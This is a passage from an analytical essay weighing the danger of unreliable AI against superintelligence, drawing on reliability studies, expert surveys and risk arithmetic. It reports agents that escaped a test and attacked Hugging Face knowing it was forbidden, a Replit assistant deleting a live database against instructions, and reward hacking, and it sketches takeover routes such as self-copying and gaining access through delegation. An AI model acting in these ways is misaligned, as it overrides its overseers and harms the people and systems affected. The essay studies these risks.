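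Some critics kept the word anyway. Four years later, a Random Lengths News article by the media scholar Nolan Higdon still called AI "deeply stupid". Higdon cites an OpenAI test in which agents escaped, apparently the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, as proof that AI systems are "unable to follow basic instructions". But METR's investigators found that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and went ahead. Higdon also accepts that AI "excels at finding vulnerabilities in cybersecurity", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is not intelligent at all.

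ITWeb makes much the same argument as Higdon but calls AI systems "unreliable". It says that when agents behave unexpectedly, investigators should look for excessive permissions, exposed credentials and poor supervision. Someone can agree with that and still think the agents were very clever.

### The jagged frontier

The best-known image for this newer view is the "jagged technological frontier", a term Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues used for the limit of GPT-4's ability in their 2023 experiment with management consultants. GPT-4 helped the consultants with many tasks but misled them on a problem chosen to be beyond its ability. The researchers called the frontier jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

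The jagged frontier resembles the edge of the "comfort zone" that Kleinberg and Mullainathan described in 2015, but crossing it can be harder to notice. Their lender left the comfort zone by moving from consumer loans to business loans, which is an obvious change, while a consultant can cross the frontier between two tasks in the same morning.

A jagged frontier can be predictable, because a firm can learn which tasks a model always fails. The firm has a harder problem if the model succeeds at a task one day and fails at it the next, or if nothing in a wrong answer shows that the task is beyond the model's ability.

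### Wrong answers instead of no answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found evidence of this second problem. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project, dating from 2020 to 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a list, and the researchers worded each type of question in 15 ways. People estimated how hard the questions were, and the researchers sorted the models' answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning that the model didn't really answer.

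Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. As models grew, wrong answers rose sharply as a share of all the questions they failed to answer correctly. AA-Omniscience later used this share as its hallucination rate.

Zhou and colleagues also found almost no range of easy questions on which people could safely rely on a model. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. A model that can add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then get it right when the user types "3913 + 92 =". In a second experiment,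 people marking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

The paper's title overstates its results. The newer models were right more often, and rewording a question affected them less. The older models' avoidance consisted mostly of text that nobody could read as an answer, not prudent refusals. Obvious nonsense is safer for the user than a plausible mistake, but a model that produces it isn't detecting the limits of its ability.

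The results are also mostly of historical interest now. The study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but we can't tell from such examples how common the faults were. Larger models also don't always give more wrong answers. If the reports about Gemini 4 Carbon are right, developers can now build a very capable model that usually says when it doesn't know.

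### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, explained in October 2025 why an impressive machine can still be years from being dependable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a Waymo car had taken him on a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was nearly ready, but it took many more years. He calls this a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes as much work again. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

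Each additional nine of reliability cuts failures to a tenth of what they were, but the success rate rises by only 9 percentage points from 90% to 99%, then by 0.9, then by 0.09. Someone who watches the success rate may conclude that progress has stalled just as the system is becoming safe to use. Others may see an early demonstration and think the work is nearly done.

Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is an engineer's impression, not a measurement. He also limits it to jobs where failure has serious consequences. He includes serious programming, since one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data, but not a hobbyist's weekend project.

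### Eight tries and seventy steps

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. In eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
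| 99% | Practically 100% | 92% |
| 99.9% | Practically 100% | 99.2% |

The same agent could be excellent for a mathematician and useless for an airline. The middle column matters to a mathematician who can check every attempted proof by computer and throw away the bad ones, but an airline whose agent answers eight customers without anyone checking needs the last column.

The 43% figure also depends on the agent having the same chance of success on every task. If it always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its average is still 90%. But if the airline picks one of the ten at random and runs it eight times, the chance of eight successes is 90%. Repeating the tenth task would never help, but the airline could give it to a person.

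Real models fall between these cases. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score, which counts a success only if the model handles ten closely related versions of a request. For one type of instruction, GPT-5 had 96% ordinary accuracy and a stricter score of 88%, while the smaller Qwen3-32B had 83% and 40%. If success on each version had been independent of success on the others, the stricter scores would have been about 66% and 16%. The failures therefore cluster on certain requests, which should make some of them easier to anticipate.

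Similar arithmetic applies to long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing a 70-step job is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. This seems to show that agents will usually fail at long jobs until they almost never make a mistake.

But the steps in a real job are rarely independent. Suppose one job in ten is unfamiliar, and the agent gets 10% of the steps wrong on those jobs and none wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it now completes about 90% of 70-step jobs without a mistake.

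Chakrabarti (2026) reports in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that a language model that invents something becomes more likely to invent something else soon afterwards, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the largest model in the abstract's scaling figures has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If agents behave the same way, some of the errors in a 1% average error rate are consequences of earlier ones, so a perfect run is more likely than the simple calculation implies. But an agent would also be less likely to recover after its first mistake.

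Correcting errors changes the calculation more. If something catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The agent then completes 70 independent steps 93% of the time, and its chance of success falls to half at about 693 steps instead of 69. The system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi completed a million moves by having copies of a model outvote each other's mistakes.

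A mistake can be corrected only if someone or something notices it while it can still be undone. An agent can't, for example, take back a payment that the recipient has already spent. An agent that checks its own work may also miss the errors that matter most. Chakrabarti found that a standard way of detecting a model's uncertainty gave fewer warnings in the conditions where the model made things up most often.

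### Measuring reliability

Finding out which of these cases an agent resembles requires running it repeatedly and under different conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to do this. The group, all at Princeton, includes Arvind Narayanan. He and Sayash Kapoor had argued in an earlier paper that benchmarks for agents miss much of what matters in practice. One example in the 2026 paper is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

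Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as more than a good average. Rabanser and colleagues drew four dimensions from those fields and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
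| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Broken tools, altered data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, telling successes from failures, and a score combining the two |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The metric for consistent success or failure is the average over all tasks of

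(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose that two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten, so it scores 1. The other succeeds three times out of five at every task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

The metric for reworded instructions is the agent's accuracy with the new wording divided by its accuracy with the original, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

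For predictability, each agent says how confident it is after finishing a task. The combined score, based on what statisticians call the Brier score, is

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Take an agent that succeeds at seven tasks out of ten. If it says 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue about which three it failed, and it scores 0.79. If it says 95% for the successes and 30% for the failures, it scores 0.97.

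The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, reworded it five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

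Over those 24 months, reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and the three companies' models did about equally well. The details were more mixed:

- Agents often failed at tasks that they had completed in another attempt. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order.
- Most coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but rewording the instructions still caused some of them trouble.
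- Calibration improved noticeably. Agents also got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were financial, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results come from the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, which added newer models and corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The range of 30% to 75% that the researchers gave for that metric when they released the preprint is therefore out of date.

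### Doubts about the measurements

The consistency formula can give a better model a lower score. A weak model that never completes a task scores 1 on it. If its successor completes the task in three attempts out of five, the score falls to 0.04, although most users would prefer the successor if failed attempts did no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models can approach a problem in more ways. Another possible reason is that larger models sometimes complete tasks that smaller ones always fail.

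The Brier score has the opposite problem. An agent that always reports complete certainty scores 0.70 if it is right 70% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time, though it detects none of its failures in either case. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but this one partly depends on it. If anything, that dependence makes the overall improvement in reliability look larger than it was.

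The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for nearly 4% of the score. The researchers connected the models to each benchmark through only one software setup, and ARC-AGI-3 has shown how much the setup can matter. They used a language model to judge safety. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in models' answers where they could, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

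The study also ends before some of the largest recent gains in capability, including GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. Astra may be more reliable than earlier models too, or the gap between capability and reliability may have grown.

Reliability can also rise more slowly than accuracy and still rise fast. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, calculate that if reliability kept improving at a constant rate, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this because, like Karpathy, they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last. They also point out that they chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they couldn't have picked them for showing slow progress.

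### What the new wording gains

The claim that AI is unreliable is easier to test than the claim that it is stupid. An airline, for example, can send its AI agent the same refund request five times and check whether the answers agree. Calling AI unreliable also lets critics accept everything it has learned to do since 2022 and still object to how people use it.

Considering reliability also helps show which jobs suit AI. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that help a person, such as a coding assistant, from agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but should not work unsupervised. For high-stakes work without supervision, Rabanser and colleagues think unpredictable failures stop mattering only when agents are right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time.

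This distinction depends on whether the person supervising the tool catches its errors. The people who marked answers for Zhou and colleagues missed many errors, and so did the doctors and radiologists who received bad advice from AI. Supervised tools may therefore need to be more reliable than Rabanser and colleagues suggest.

### What it gives up

An argument based on unreliability could become outdated, because ordinary engineering may be enough to fix the problem. Calibration has already improved, and developers can add checks, voting and ways to undo mistakes.

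Some of this engineering has a drawback. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) includes an experiment that rewarded a small model for both correct answers and accurate confidence. On competition mathematics, the model's Brier score generally improved throughout training, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. A developer who rewards both may get a model that reports its confidence more accurately but makes more mistakes.

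Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that engineering also has a theoretical limit, because every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed. On this account, more context can remove some of the uncertainty about the right output, but the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself. This seems right, but it doesn't give people an advantage over machines. If a customer asks for "a nice hotel", a human travel agent can't be sure which one the customer would like either, and both the agent and the model would do better to ask.

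The new wording also no longer implies that AI is too limited to be dangerous by itself. Slate claimed that no AI could ever harm people unless they explicitly gave it the opportunity. That was easier to believe about a system that only completed text than about the agents that got into Hugging Face on their own. An unreliable system can be extremely capable, and its capability may make its failures more damaging.

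Even perfect reliability would not make a system safe. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. Greater reliability could make such an agent more harmful.

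## Whether superintelligence is the lesser danger

Premise 4 of the incompetence argument is that superintelligence is a smaller danger than incompetent systems. Evidence that current systems are unreliable bears only on the danger from incompetence, so proponents need a further reason to think the danger from superintelligence is smaller.

### Impossible, distant or easy to stop

*Fear artificial stupidity* claims that superintelligence is impossible. If so, premise 4 would follow. But a system might not need human understanding or consciousness to plan better than people do. More writers have said only that superintelligence is distant. AI's rapid progress has made this harder to defend, and a distant danger can still be the greater one, just as an asteroid due in 2080 could do far more harm than this year's floods.

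Others doubt that a superintelligence would be hostile. In her earlier writing, Melanie Mitchell had ranked superintelligence as a low concern, but only among near-term worries. In a 2024 interview with El País, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she went further and called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, but they recognised that the attack was wrong and went ahead anyway.

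A related argument is that people would have many chances to intervene. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Other writers point out that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that it could fire weapons only if it had access to them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the most promising time to intervene is before anyone builds one, but developers would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause, but no leading AI company paused.

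Their reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If a system is far better than people at nearly everything, it is also better at escaping human control. But the definition doesn't show that a real system would reach that level before people noticed and stopped it.

### Limited attention

Dennett complained that superintelligence distracts people from a nearer danger, and many critics have since agreed with him. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who advocate self-regulation dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. Its second premise is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today.

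Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. The researchers accept that some trade-offs may exist, since work on one kind of risk may not reduce another. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, so readers may want to check the paper's examples, though the veto is on public record.

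Even if the distraction were real, it would not establish premise 4. Suppose a town spends so much time discussing its dam that nobody repairs a leaking gas main. The council should repair the gas main, but its neglect would not show whether a gas explosion would kill more people than a flood.

### No harm so far

In 2023 Domingos defended his old position more simply, saying that no harm had yet come from AI being too intelligent. If he meant superintelligence, this was true only because no superintelligent system existed, just as it was true in July 1945 that nobody had ever died in a nuclear attack.

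People who feared superintelligence, like those who did not, expected it to have done no harm by 2023. Evidence favours one view over another only if it is more likely on that view, so by Bayes' rule the absence of harm should not change the odds that superintelligence is dangerous.

Domingos's claim is stronger if it concerns a trend. Machines became much more capable between 1985 and 2023, and the harm they did still came mostly from their mistakes. That gives some reason to expect the same of slightly better machines. But the trend is weaker evidence about machines far more capable than any in the record, and the Hugging Face attack has since caused harm that less capable agents probably could not have caused.

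### The Argument from Human Frailty

The incompetence argument puts much of the blame on people, who trust machines too much and check them too little. The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the same observation. Swoboda and colleagues set it out in five steps:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is true, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
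3. People can therefore reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If people can reduce the risk in this way, and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little such need. "Frailty" here includes ignorance, bias and vices such as recklessness, and organisations can be frail too.

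Swoboda and colleagues question whether frailty is always necessary. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender can reply that carelessly combining results or handing research over to AI agents is itself a frailty. But if every human contribution to a disaster counts as frailty, the first step is true of any technology, and the advice to reduce frailty is too vague to use unless people study takeovers to make it specific.

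They also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough. This is a problem for the second step, because knowing that something is necessary for a disaster helps only if people can remove it. For example, house fires need oxygen, but people don't prevent them by removing the air from their homes.

They judge the conclusion "not convincingly substantiated". Their judgment is about how to spend resources and leaves open the possibility that incompetent AI is the greater danger. That would depend on how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be.

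### Comparing expected deaths

Suppose that unreliable AI systems kill 10,000 people a year. With eight billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 800,000 would cause the same number of deaths on average:

8,000,000,000 × 1/800,000 = 10,000

| Deaths a year from unreliable systems | Yearly extinction risk that matches them | The same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 80,000 |
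| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80 |

On this reckoning, someone who thinks unreliable AI kills 10,000 people a year can accept premise 4 only if the risk of extinction from superintelligence is below about 1 in 8,000 a century. Published forecasts are much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a forecasting tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Spread over 75 years, that is about 1 in 2,500 a year, or 3.2 million expected deaths annually. The 3% came from the tournament's subject experts, while its superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, said about 0.4%, which is still more than 400,000 expected deaths a year.

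These sums include only people alive today. Superintelligence looks even worse by comparison if they also include the future generations that extinction would prevent.

One objection is that the probabilities are invented. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that estimates are especially hard to calibrate for risks without historical base rates, such as AI pursuing its own goals. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's leading researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. The probability chosen can decide which danger ranks higher. An extinction risk of 10% a century means about eight million expected deaths a year, while a risk of one in a million a century means about 80.

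This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that superintelligence is the greater danger, and equally anyone who claims to know that it is the lesser one, because both claims require a view about the probability. Someone who thinks no estimate is worth anything should say that the ranking is unknown.

Another objection is that such sums give too much weight to tiny chances of vast losses. In Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger promises Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward if he hands over his wallet. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the trade look worthwhile. Most people conclude that something has gone wrong with the method, and they may feel the same about letting a 1-in-800,000 chance of extinction outweigh 10,000 certain deaths.

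That reaction seems reasonable if the risk is 1 in 800,000, but it is less reasonable if the risk is 3% or even 0.4% a century, because people buy insurance and build flood defences against risks of that size. The objection therefore supports premise 4 only if the probability is already known to be tiny, which is the point in dispute.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks, including "lack of capability or robustness" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

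Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, and once assuming that those bodies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

On average, the experts gave AI pursuing its own goals a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions and a 9% chance with them. With precautions, the chance for lack of capability or robustness was between 5% and 10%, since none of the 24 risks fell below 5% and it was not among the five that stayed above 10%. The experts therefore rated it at most about one percentage point more likely to cause a catastrophe than AI pursuing its own goals, and at most about four points less likely. Neither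 risk was among the five with the highest average severity.

The study cannot rank the two dangers in the way premise 4 requires, although this result seems to suggest that they are of similar size. Its definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Human extinction and a very expensive software failure would both count. The period it covers also ends in 2030, so the answers provide little evidence about a superintelligence that arrives later.

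The categories don't match the two sides of premise 4 either. AI pursuing its own goals includes reward hacking, which today's systems already do. One expert expected most of the trouble to come from many narrow systems pursuing goals such as profit, and thought a single superintelligence less likely within five years. Harm from incompetent systems is also spread over several categories:

- AI that inadvertently spreads false information was among the five most severe risks, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe without new precautions.
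- Competition between developers also made the top five, at 16.6%, partly because it could lead them to release error-prone systems.
- Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to premise 2, came only 20th for severity. It came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding these figures together, because the categories overlap and one disaster could belong to several.

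The percentages may be too high. On average, the experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. If the experts exaggerated every risk by a similar amount, the comparison between two risks would be more reliable than the percentages, but nobody knows whether they did.

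### Large-scale harm from mediocre AI

*Slopworld 2035*, a 2025 essay by a blogger who writes as titotal, describes a future in which unreliable AI causes something much worse than many small accidents. In the story, AI remains less intelligent than people, but hype, overconfidence and greed lead them to put it in charge of society anyway. It brings stagnation and inequality, and humanity loses control of its future.

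The essay is fiction with an argument attached, so it shows at most that such a future is conceivable. But the worry seems to deserve attention. About 60 million people die each year. If bad advice from AI in medicine, engineering and government raised that number by 1%, it would cause 600,000 extra deaths a year. A yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 13,000 would cause the same number of expected deaths, and that risk is higher than the one implied by the superforecasters' estimate.

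A 1% increase in the death rate might also be hard to notice, because a bad flu season can change a country's death rate by more than that, and no single death would be recorded as caused by AI. By the time anyone worked out what had happened, the people who used to do the work might have retired or lost their skills. But institutions would have strong reasons to stop using systems that made them visibly worse than their competitors. The scenario is therefore most plausible in fields such as medicine or law, where customers often cannot judge the quality of what they receive. It also leaves out the benefits of good AI systems, which might prevent more deaths than bad ones cause.

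Mediocre AI could also cause a sudden disaster. An expert in the Delphi study warned of fragile AI components with no backup in critical infrastructure or defence systems. If there were a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that an AI error would start a war that killed 800 million people, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year. Nobody knows whether that probability is realistic, but the false report about a Chinese ship shows how such a war might begin. Anyone who includes unlikely catastrophes when estimating the danger of superintelligence should also include them for incompetent AI.

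### Handing power to a capable system

Careless delegation could also help a superintelligence take control. Critics of takeover stories often ask how a program would get access to money, laboratories or weapons. It might break in, but it would not need to if companies and governments had already given it access to save time. Each time they did so, they would remove one of the chances to intervene that those critics rely on.

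The process could start well before anyone built a superintelligence. One expert in the Delphi study feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Saeri and colleagues also cite an argument that ordinary people have power partly because economies and states need their labour and consent. If AI replaced that labour, strikes would have less effect, and governments might have less reason to listen to voters.

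Some precautions would help against both dangers. If a hospital limits what its scheduling program can change, the program can do less harm whether it miscalculates or has a bad goal. Domingos's remedy of smarter machines would help only with miscalculations.

The warning signs differ too. An unreliable program makes mistakes, and people who notice them can take away its authority. A highly capable program with the wrong goal might perform perfectly for years, because good performance persuades people to give it more access. A hospital that extends a program's authority after every successful year would probably notice an unreliable program in time, but it could keep giving more authority to a capable program with the wrong goal until it was too late to stop it.
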